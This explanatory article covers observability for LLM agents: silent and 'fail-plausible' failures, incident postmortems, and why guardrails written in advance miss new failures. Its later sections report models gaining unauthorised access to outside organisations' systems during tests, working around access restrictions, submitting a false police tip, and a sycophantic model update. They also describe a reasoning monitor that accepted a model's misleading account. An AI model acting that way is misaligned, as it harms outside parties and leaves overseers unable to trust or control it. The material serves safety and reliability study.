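# Observability for deployed LLM agents: finding and learning from failures nobody anticipated

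## What is observability for an AI agent, and what counts as an unanticipated failure?

Observability is the degree to which a system's recorded data let people answer questions they had not thought of when they built it. Software engineers took the term from control theory, and it now also covers AI agents, in which a large language model (LLM) decides step by step what to do next. Agents need observability because they seldom stop when they meet a situation their builders never considered. An agent usually interprets the situation somehow, carries on, and produces an answer that reads well. To find such a failure, someone has to go back to the record of what happened and ask a new question about it.

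### Agents, runs and traces

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. The model requests a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and picks the next step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs emit about their own operation, similarly describes an agent in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as needing access to external tools and the ability to plan and execute a task "in a self-directed fashion". The harness is the software around the model, comprising the prompts, the tools, the memory, the permissions and the loop that calls the model at each step. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from request to final output.

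A trace is the ordered record of one run, made up of spans. Each span records a single operation, with its start, its end, the parent operation it belongs to, and attributes, which are labelled values such as a customer number. Engineers devised this format before LLM agents existed, to follow a web request through several services, and it adapts easily to agents. In *A^2E* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, the topmost span represents the whole run, and the spans beneath it represent reasoning steps, model calls and tool calls. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) uses the same structure. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such records are only partly structured, because the span types and parent-child links have a fixed form while the user's questions, the retrieved documents and the model's messages are mostly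 free text.

In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests, with 10,000 runs a day. In an ordinary run, the model reads the customer's message, calls an order lookup with the customer's number, reads the returned list of orders, checks the order against the refund rules, and either issues the refund or explains why it can't. Some customers had two accounts, which the shop has merged. Their orders are now stored under the customer number that was kept, but the lookup still searches under the old one. It returns an empty list with a success code, and the agent politely tells the customer that they have no orders. This happens in 0.3% of runs, or 30 a day.

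The trace of such a run looks normal. It shows a model call, a tool call that took the usual time and returned success, a second model call, and a polite reply. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span has a status, and the default, "Unset", means the operation completed without an error. Every span in the merged-account run would keep that default. The error rate doesn't rise, response times stay typical, and the dashboards show no problem.

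### Where the word comes from

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced observability around 1960 as a property of controlled physical systems. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines a system's state as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. Inputs are the forces acting on the system, and outputs are whatever someone can observe directly. Nobody can measure the state itself, but if the system is observable, one can work out the state from the outputs.

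For linear systems with constant coefficients the answer is exact. Leave the inputs aside, and write the state at step t as a list of n numbers, x(t):

x(t+1) = F x(t)

y(t) = H x(t)

The matrix F describes how the state evolves, and H describes which part of it reaches the output y. The system is completely observable if and only if the matrix formed by stacking H, HF, HF², …, HFⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which is equivalent to the criterion in Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968). This means that n successive readings of y must contain enough independent information to determine all n numbers in the state.

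Suppose the state of a train moving at constant speed consists of its position and speed, and we can measure only its position. One reading doesn't determine the speed, but subtracting two readings taken a second apart does, so the system is observable. If the state also includes the temperature in the driver's cab, the system is no longer completely observable, because the temperature affects neither position nor speed and so position readings can't reveal it. Under the 1963 definition, a system is not completely observable if we can rewrite its state variables so that one group affects neither the outputs nor the remaining variables.

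The 1968 lectures also contain a remark that carries over to software with no mathematics at all. Outputs, Kalman wrote, are "many-to-one functions of the state", so different states can produce the same output. In the refund example, one customer has never ordered anything and another has a merged account. Both runs show the same success code, the same empty list and much the same reply. If those are all that the shop keeps, nobody can tell the two customers apart afterwards, however hard they search. If the trace also holds the customer number, and the shop can match it to the history of account mergers, they can. (The "state" at issue here is the situation of the run: what the model had in front of it, what the tools returned, what was true of the customer. Reading the activations inside the neural network is a different field, interpretability.)

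### Observability and monitoring in software

Software engineers use the word "observability" more loosely, because they have no equations for a system like a web shop. Bryan Cantrill made an early case for it in his 2006 ACM Queue article *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using an example from Sun Microsystems. In 1997, a new 64-processor machine kept stalling for minutes at a time during a benchmark. Sun's engineers could see the symptom, but to test each new hypothesis they needed data that the system did not provide, so they had to write and load new kernel code. A mistake in that code meant a reboot of about 90 minutes. They took nearly a week to discover that a wrong setting had turned the machine into a network router, a problem Cantrill called obvious "in retrospect".

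O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a 2022 handbook, defines observability as a measure of how well people can understand and explain any state their system gets into, "no matter how novel or bizarre", without first shipping new code. The chapter's practical tests include whether a team can isolate the requests of a single user who complains, find what is odd about them, and then search everyone else's requests for the same oddity.

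Monitoring, by contrast, means watching for conditions that someone specified in advance. A team picks a metric, sets a threshold, and gets an alert when the metric crosses it. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether people have to choose their questions before a failure or can form them after it. For the refund agent, monitoring might be an alert that fires when more than 1% of order lookups return an error. Merged accounts would never trigger it, because those lookups return success. With good observability, an engineer who hears from one angry customer can open that run, notice the empty list, pull up every run from the past month with an empty list, and compare the customers in them. About 900 of those runs would come from merged accounts. This search works even if nobody foresaw the problem, as long as someone kept the records.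 The shop still wants alerts for known conditions, because they are faster than searching after a complaint.

Vendors define observability differently, and their definitions tend to match what they sell. The O'Reilly chapter criticizes companies that use the word as a synonym for telemetry, the data a system emits, and market it as the "three pillars" of metrics, logs and traces, though its authors concede that they are vendors too. Honeycomb, which sells observability tools, says it adopted the term in 2016, ten years after Cantrill's article, from Wikipedia's entry on control systems. Majors (2024), one of the handbook's authors, said in the talk *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?* that the definition had been "debated to death", and settled for calling observability a property of complex systems, like reliability or performance.

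People who work on agents have continued this argument. In TWIML's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), a podcast episode sponsored by Clark's company, Clark puts logging at the bottom of a hierarchy, monitoring for known signals above it, and analytics that surface "unknown unknowns" at the top. *Taxi* (2026), a paper on analysing large numbers of agent runs, also treats logging as insufficient. It calls for a structured overview of behaviour across all the runs and a way for users to ask arbitrarily complex questions about that behaviour. This stricter sense of observability is the useful one for failures that nobody anticipated, because a store of traces that no one can search would satisfy the looser definitions but leave the merged accounts undiscovered.

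### Why unhandled cases used to be visible

Conventional software often reports an error when it meets a case that nobody wrote code for. For example, a program that expects a date raises an exception if it receives the word "yesterday". Unless other code catches the exception, execution stops, the error log records the line of code at fault, and the error count goes up. The programmer did not have to foresee that particular word, because any input that fits none of the forms the code accepts causes an exception.

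Older chatbots had a rough equivalent. A typical one scored each message against a fixed list of intents, such as "track my parcel" and "change my address". If no score was high enough, the bot sent a fallback reply such as "Sorry, I didn't understand that." Staff could collect and read the messages that had led to the fallback, and learn what customers wanted that the bot could not do.

An LLM agent has no such branch by default. It interprets whatever it is given, including a misspelt request, an empty list, or an error page where an order history should be. A builder can add a branch, for instance by telling the model to hand over to a person whenever something looks wrong. That only helps if the model treats the case as odd, and an empty list can look like an ordinary customer with no orders. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant agent in continuous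 use, coined "fail-plausible" for systems that turn an internal error into coherent false output. Its working definition of a silent failure is also worth adopting: a failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on.

Older software can also fail without raising an error, so the contrast with agents is one of degree. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them. Old chatbots sometimes matched a message to the wrong intent with a score too high to trigger a fallback. And an agent's harness is ordinary code that can raise exceptions, for example when a tool times out.

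Many defects in that ordinary code also go unnoticed. *Silent and Costly* (2026) examined 120 defects in how agent software used prompt caching, which saves money by reusing earlier computation, and found that 108 of them (90%) raised no error. Most of the 108 wasted money or time without making an answer wrong, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often agents give wrong answers without raising an error. It does show how much detection depends on a crash, which the paper identifies as the only symptom that an ordinary check catches. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that HTTP 200, the web success code that operators take as a sign of a healthy service, is no evidence that an agent has worked correctly.

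### Known and checked, known but unchecked, never conceived

Anticipating a failure is separate from checking for it. Suppose the shop's engineers foresaw that the agent might refund more than the customer had paid, and made the harness block any such refund. This failure is known and checked. The check is a guardrail, meaning that it is fixed before deployment and blocks or alters what an agent receives, does or produces. The engineers could also write a monitor, an automatic process that reads runs, live or afterwards, and flags some of them. A monitor may apply a simple rule or have a second language model, called an LLM judge, assess the run.

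Suppose the team also knows that the agent sometimes quotes the wrong return deadline for sale items, but nobody has written the planned test for it. This failure is known but unchecked. No alert fires when customers receive wrong deadlines, so the failure may be as silent as the merged accounts. But the team knows what to look for and can start checking for it by writing the test.

A failure is unanticipated if no check, test or category existed for its kind when it happened. A failure kind is a recurring way of going wrong that people can name and recognise again. One example is telling customers with merged accounts that they have no orders, which happens in 30 runs a day. This failure was unanticipated because nobody had thought of merged accounts, so no check, test or category covered them.

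It can be hard to say whether a team anticipated a failure. Knowing that an agent may give a wrong answer is too general to count, because it doesn't help anyone recognise the next instance. If it did count, no failure would ever be unanticipated. "The lookup may return incomplete data" is a harder case. If it was on the engineers' list, and a colleague who had read the list would have recognised a merged-account run as an instance, then the failure was known but unchecked. The answer also depends on whose knowledge is considered, and when. Another team may have met the same bug a year earlier, and once the engineers here find and name it, any later occurrence is a known failure.

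Unanticipated failures are not always silent. If an agent's harness crashes in a way nobody foresaw, the exception log is enough to reveal the problem. The merged accounts are both unanticipated and silent, so they can persist for a long time because nobody is looking for them and no signal prompts anyone to start. Only the 30 customers a day see any sign of trouble, and some of them will presumably write in again and get the same answer.

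## What do unanticipated failures look like in real use, and who notices them?

The refund agent is invented, but Wu collected real failures of the same sort from a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since early March 2026. Its owner talks to it over WhatsApp and Discord. It also runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Several of these use a language model to digest the owner's notes or the day's research papers, then send the result as a message. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, and 827 checks on its configuration and deployment.

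Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents with a silent phase, a period when something was failing or had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The count excludes obvious crashes because the operator handled them as routine work. Some incidents involved several lost signals, and Wu counted at least 28 silent failures in total.

### Five ways for an error to escape notice

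Wu first sorted the incidents by which job had failed, but the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. The five final classes instead group the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | How the error escapes notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The code is right, but the production computer behaves differently from the development one | A badly encoded character killed a monitoring script, which stayed dead for 7 days |
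| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | The code and its tests share an assumption that is false in production | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A layer of software drops the error or strips out its cause | The evening digest failed two days running with "502: Bad Gateway", when the real cause was an exhausted free quota |
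| D. Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | A language model turns misplaced material into confident false statements | The assistant reported a "platform crisis" that did not exist |
| E. Omissions and forensic blind spots | 8 | Someone skips a deployment step, or the diagnostic tool itself is blocked | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler |

Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has run servers. Wu traces classes C and E to earlier research on "gray failure", in which a component degrades while its health checks continue to pass. Wu considers only class D specific to systems built on language models.

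But even in the familiar classes, a language model adds new ways to fail. In one class B incident, a program read a model's answer by line position, expecting a title on one line, a description on the next, and so on. The model occasionally left out a line, which moved every later field up by one, and users received messages with a separator string where the title should have been.

In a class E incident, the agent dealt with an alert and then wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as a scratch file. The surrounding software reserved that file name for a special mode, and any text in the file switched the mode on. The model then received instructions to reply with only an acknowledgement code if nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. As a result, every message the user sent for 13 hours got an empty reply, even though each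 component was working as its designers intended.

### From a malformed character to a false analysis

The fabricated platform crisis began in a nightly job that looks for connections among roughly 290 notes. One set of model calls summarises the notes in batches, and a further call combines the summaries. The failure went as follows:

1. Some text scraped from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is not valid text on its own.
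2. The program writing the notes into a request hit that character and raised an exception partway through, leaving a truncated request.
3. The next program in line rejected the request with HTTP 400, the web code for a malformed request.
4. The summarising step printed the error message to standard output, the channel through which a program hands over its results. (Programs have a separate channel, standard error, for diagnostics.) The script that had called it therefore took the error message for a summary and saved it in a cache.
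5. The combining model, under instructions to find signals that cut across different fields, received a cache full of lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models and datasets.
6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

No alarm went off, and the tests kept passing. The job turned an HTTP error into an industry analysis, which is fail-plausible behaviour in Wu's sense. Unlike a gray failure, where health checks lack the evidence they need, a fail-plausible failure gives the reader false evidence that the system is working. If the job had forwarded the error text, the owner would have seen at once that something had broken.

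However, the text "HTTP Error 400" was in the cache and in the second model's prompt, so anyone with a record of that prompt could have found the cause by reading it. Merged accounts are harder to find because the word "error" appears nowhere in those runs. The most important repair was a single operator that sent the diagnostic message to the other channel.

The remaining three class D incidents fit the definition less well. In one, an automatic alert ended up in the chat history as if the assistant had said it. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In another, the evening digest announced a software release that had never happened, because the model saw a list of papers relevant to the owner's project and inferred that the project had shipped. The list lacked a label saying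 what it was for, but it was accurate, so there was no error to disguise. In the last, no model fabricated anything. A model call failed, and a simple backup routine sent out leftover headings as though they were a weekly review. A status file recorded that the model had written the review, and the owner took weeks to notice.

Wu separates each incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the fault, and a concealer that hides it. In the platform crisis, the malformed character was only the trigger. Even if a team cleaned it up, they could still get an invented story the next time any other error message reached the cache.

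### Who noticed, and after how long

A person found about 70% of these silent failures by reading what the assistant had sent. The remarks that exposed them were ordinary, such as "this digest looks shallow" or a complaint that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. The operator later set aside half an hour a week for this kind of reading, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more than the automated checks did.

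Wu gives no comparable numbers for the other channels. Running the code on the production machine accounts for a "high" share, and the system's checks on itself, including a daily model-based observer added during the study, for a "rising" one. Unit tests found close to none, but that follows from how Wu chose the incidents. A fault that a test had caught would never have become a silent failure, so the figure says little about how useful tests are in general. (A separate audit of whether the existing checks could have caught the incidents is a better guide to that.)

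According to Wu, the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive kept failing, and the operators ruled out six explanations before the operating system's log showed that macOS was denying access to scheduled programs. The operators evidently knew for weeks that the backup was failing, but the cause stayed hidden because macOS was also blocking their diagnostic tools. The tools returned empty results, which the operators' software recorded as normal.

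How long a failure went unnoticed had little to do with how complicated the faulty code was. Ordinary coding mistakes surfaced quickly, at the next test or run. The failures that went unnoticed for a long time occurred where no test ran, such as in the gap between the list of jobs that should exist and the scheduler's actual list. Wu estimates that noticing a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

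All these figures come from one system, on one operating system, with one human operator. That operator and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, built the system, wrote the postmortems and assigned the classes, and nobody independent checked the assignments. Claude also drafted the paper. Wu has published the postmortems, so outsiders can check the details, and says that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. It probably also reflects an unusually well-informed one, since someone who built a digest is more likely to notice when it looks thin. Any failures still undetected in June are missing from the collection, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed could be much more than 60 days.

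### How other teams check their agents

Many other teams also rely on people, as Wu's operator does. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot, and interviewed development teams for 20 case studies. Of the deployed agents, 74% depended primarily on human evaluation, with LLM judges and other methods in a supporting role. Three quarters of teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different users and compare the results.

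The design of these agents gives people many chances to notice mistakes. Sixty-eight percent take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. More than nine in ten serve people rather than other software, and about half mainly serve the company's own employees. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often released an agent internally first, because mistakes there did less harm and someone was around to catch them. Even agents for outside customers typically assist a human expert, who checks the final output.

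This doesn't confirm Wu's 70%, because Pan and colleagues asked how teams evaluate their agents, not how they first learned of a failure nobody expected. A team that relies mainly on human evaluation could still have its reviewers score each answer against a fixed list of criteria, which might never expose a new kind of failure. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and answered between April and November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

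Still, the two studies suggest that detection depends heavily on someone reading the output, which gets harder as the number of runs grows. Reading all 10,000 of the refund agent's daily runs at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours every day. Even then, a reviewer who saw only the agent's replies would miss the merged accounts, which the customers could recognize as a mistake.

### When users notice before the company does

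Two postmortems from 2025 describe users in that position. Both are about models in public use rather than a particular agent, but a fault in a model also affects any agent built on it.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were good. Over the next two days, the company monitored user feedback and internal signals and concluded that something was wrong. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

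This failure fits the previous section's definition of known but unchecked, because OpenAI's researchers were already studying sycophancy but none of the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model measured it. The expert testers' remarks did give people a signal before the release, but it was too vague to outweigh the favourable numbers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that took longer to find. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to servers set up for a different kind of request. Two more bugs followed in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers then made the routing error much more frequent. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of that model's requests.

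Users complained of worse answers throughout August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual level, and it began to investigate only towards the end of the month. It started rolling out a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets a test question right. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading failing conversations that users had not reported.

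In both cases, the first clear evidence after release came from outside the company's tests. How quickly each company acted depended a good deal on how many people the fault affected. Everyone who used ChatGPT got the flattering model, and OpenAI rolled it back within days. The Claude fault affected 0.8% of requests, so complaints about it were easy to mistake for noise.

### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

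Sometimes there is no user to report a failure. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this prompted Anthropic to start checking, two days later, whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. By the end of July, Anthropic had found serious failures in records it had held for months.

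In these tests a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and within a day found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, about three months before.

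Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, the security system of a public software registry automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after the model uploaded it, but Anthropic learned of the run only through its own review.

The company had been keeping these transcripts without reading most of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but otherwise generally applied automated review to a sample afterwards. If six runs out of 141,006 are affected, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a random 10% sample has about a 47% chance. Even if the sample included an affected run, the reviewer would still have to recognise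 the problem within roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

The July search was incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed transcripts from a set of runs that also had internet access. According to its follow-up assessment of 9 September, Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July review could not have caught it because the run was not among the 141,006 it covered.

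Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its adversarial testing team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and environments in which models train by trial and error. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

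The search found all four known incidents, which is a reasonable sign that the method works for similar cases. But Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, and the first stage would discard any failure that left no signs of internet access. The result doesn't show that the 481 million transcripts contain no other serious failure. The search is a good illustration of observability because Anthropic could use old records to answer a new question, though the idea for that question came from OpenAI.

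Anthropic also revised its reading of the transcripts. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the systems they had reached were part of a simulation. By September it thought this reasoning was biased, as the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real, and it regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic also ran its new after-the-fact monitors, which read the models' reasoning, on the three incidents from July. They missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. As with Wu's fabricated analysis, the account was plausible but wrong, though here it misled a monitor. Anthropic's live blocking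 monitors did catch the behaviour reliably, but the company had built them after the incidents.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. During a clean-up of its training environments earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags from automatic monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

### Tests, internal use and a false police tip

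All four incidents happened in tests, where the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released products. They are evidence of how long a failure can sit unread in a company's records, but not of how often customers' agents do such things. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

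A further disclosure on 9 October is somewhat closer to everyday conditions because it covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well as its evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which the company notified. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

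On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police tip form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been making up example tasks for itself on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out, and one of those pages listed unsolved murders and included the form. No customer had asked for this, so there was no user who might have noticed a problem with the result.

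Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission, including the time Anthropic took to find the run and then to report it. The police had not known about the tip until then. When they searched the website's records, they found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. This limited the harm, but it also meant that the people best placed to recognise the tip as false never read it.

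## Why do guardrails written in advance miss what nobody anticipated?

A merged-account run would have got past all the common kinds of guardrail, even if the shop with the refund agent had installed every kind before launch and each was competently written.

### Four guardrails and one merged account

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule about format or permission. A format rule checks a message against a schema, a machine-readable description of what the message may contain, such as a customer number with eight digits or a list of orders returned by a lookup. A permission rule states which tools the agent may call and with what values. Ordinary code applies both, so they are fast and always give the same result for the same input. But they can catch a bad case only if it differs from a good one in something code can match. The merged-account run passes both kinds of rule because the customer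 number has eight digits, the agent has permission to look up orders, and an empty list is a valid list.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, measured a close parallel in commercial data services. They sent slightly wrong requests to live services from 27 vendors. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the seniority "vp" and none for "vice_president", with a success code both times. Where the schema spelled out a restriction, a wrong request produced an error in all 111 cases. Where the restriction existed only as a sentence in the documentation, 44 of 61 wrong requests failed silently. The researchers then gave such services to agents built on 12 models. In 94 runs the agent ended up with no results. It tried a different value in 11 of them and never recovered the data, and in 41% it told the user, falsely, that nothing existed. (Li and colleagues disclose a tie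 to the company whose software checked the requests.)

More careful rules don't necessarily help. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested a hand-written pack of rules for cloud software. On cases the rule writers had not used, accuracy rose only from 48% to 56%, and it did not improve in the categories where the danger depends on what an action means.

A trained classifier, usually a small model, instead learns from texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe" to predict the label of a new text. It can recognise a threat that matches no rule, but it depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones and on the harm being visible in the text. The merged customer gets a courteous reply with no threats, private data or dangerous instructions, so a classifier would pass it, which is correct according to the labels it learned from.

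An LLM judge with a written policy needs no labelled examples. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in the company's coding agent. Actions that cannot change anything and edits to files inside the project skip the judge. It assesses every other action before it runs, using more than twenty rules about what to block and general instructions for working out what the action does and whether the user authorised it. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so hostile text in a result cannot influence it. At the shop, such a judge would receive the customer's question and a permitted lookup, but not the empty list. Even if it did receive the list, the agent's reply would comply with a policy against inventing orders, because it reports the list faithfully.

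Finally, thresholds stop a run that takes too many steps or spends too much. In Claude Code, the agent stops and a person takes over after the judge refuses three times in a row or 20 times in a session. A threshold catches a failure only if the failure raises the number being measured. The merged-account run ends after one lookup and is among the cheapest of the day, so a limit on steps or spending would not stop it.

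### The argument from fixed categories

All four guardrails pass the run for the same reason. Each check bases its verdict only on features of a run that its author chose, such as the length of a number or the wording of a reply. Two runs with the same values for those features get the same verdict, so if one run is fine and the other is a failure, the check must be wrong about one of them, however carefully its author tuned it. A customer who has never ordered and one with a merged account differ in their account history, which none of the shop's guardrails uses.

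Kalman's point about many-to-one outputs also applies here, except that whoever wrote the check discards the information, which may still be in the shop's database. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to evidence. A log may record that an agent sent a message but not whether the message contained protected data. No procedure can then recover the answer from that log, even if the log is otherwise complete and nobody has tampered with it.

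The argument is weaker against an LLM judge, because nobody lists the features it may use. The guardrail's developer fixes only the judge's input and the policy describing what to look for.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, blocking everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem holds even for a policy that is precise and captures what its writers want, but it does not establish how often errors occur. It is less relevant to the refund agent than the paper's title suggests, because the shop can check whether an account has merged with one database query, but no policy mentions merged accounts.

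### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Some writers on AI oversight, including Janssen, also cite a result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a fact about a game. Player D (the disturbance) picks a row of a table, then player R (the regulator) sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants as few different outcomes as possible.

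Ashby first considers only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Take nine rows and three columns. Any given outcome appears at most once per column, so at most three times in the table. R has to land on one cell in each of the nine rows, and no single outcome can cover more than three of them, so R must accept at least three different outcomes. With r rows and c columns:

number of different outcomes ≥ r / c

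If we measure each variety as a logarithm, this becomes V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator's moves). To reduce the variety of outcomes further, the regulator needs more moves.

A guardrail that can only pass or block doesn't have to fail just because the world can produce endless situations, since Ashby's bound depends on the condition on the columns. Ashby relaxes that condition. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the bound drops to r / (k × c). A guard that refuses everything produces the same outcome, "nothing happens", in every row, so k equals r and the law no longer requires any variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes a similar objection to the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. Its example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using two actions,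 increasing or decreasing its random movement.

Ashby also stresses that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about tables, so applying it to a particular guardrail requires showing that the guardrail's situation can be described by the kind of table the theorem covers. Janssen, who uses the law to argue against relying on periodic audits alone, therefore calls this argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

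Ashby later remarked that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. The shop's table has only two rows, which limits how much it can regulate.

| | Send the reply | Hold it for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has never ordered | Correct answer | Needless delay |
| Customer has a merged account | False answer | Staff can find the orders |

Two moves are enough to get both rows right, and the shop's guard has both. But it makes the same move in each row because it receives the same information. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do given what it senses. Ashby's law concerns effective variety. Access to the account history would therefore help the shop's guard, but more moves would not.

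### How classifiers do on unfamiliar inputs

Trained classifiers can perform poorly on inputs that don't resemble their training data. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) scored several guards by F1, a figure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a guard catches most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. Llama Guard 3, which was trained on prompts and replies, scored 7.3 on records of agent runs. PolicyGuard, which is built to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 on the benchmark made for it but 7.1 on the agent runs. Two general models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 62 and 82 on all three benchmarks in the comparison.

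The guards' confidence was unreliable too. On at least one unfamiliar type of input, every public guard in the comparison had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. That undermines the common practice of sending only the uncertain cases to a person.

*AgentDoG* (2026) also found that general models did much better than existing specialised guards on agent runs, and suggests that the guards had learned mostly from short dialogues. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, a specialised guard caught 21% of unsafe actions and a general model with suitable instructions caught 48%. Training on agent runs helps, but a guard that has to act in time can judge only the steps so far, and according to *StepGuard* (2026) the gains in judging whole runs do not consistently carry over to single steps.

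Most of these tests change the format or setting but not the kind of harm, so they are indirect evidence about failures nobody anticipated. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested new kinds of harm most directly, with more encouraging results. It left whole risk topics out of a classifier's training. The classifier did about as well on three of the four topics as if it had been trained on them, but its accuracy fell to 62.2% on the fourth, copyright. So a classifier can learn a fairly general concept of an unsafe request. Copyright may have been harder because a request for song lyrics reads much like any other request, and the reply to a merged customer looks even more ordinary.

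Pham and colleagues also show that training can repair some of the damage. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats and trained a small guard on them, and the guard's score on agent runs rose from 9.8 to 66.4. They do not claim that the guard would work in new domains or catch new kinds of failure.

### Wu's audit of 15 incidents

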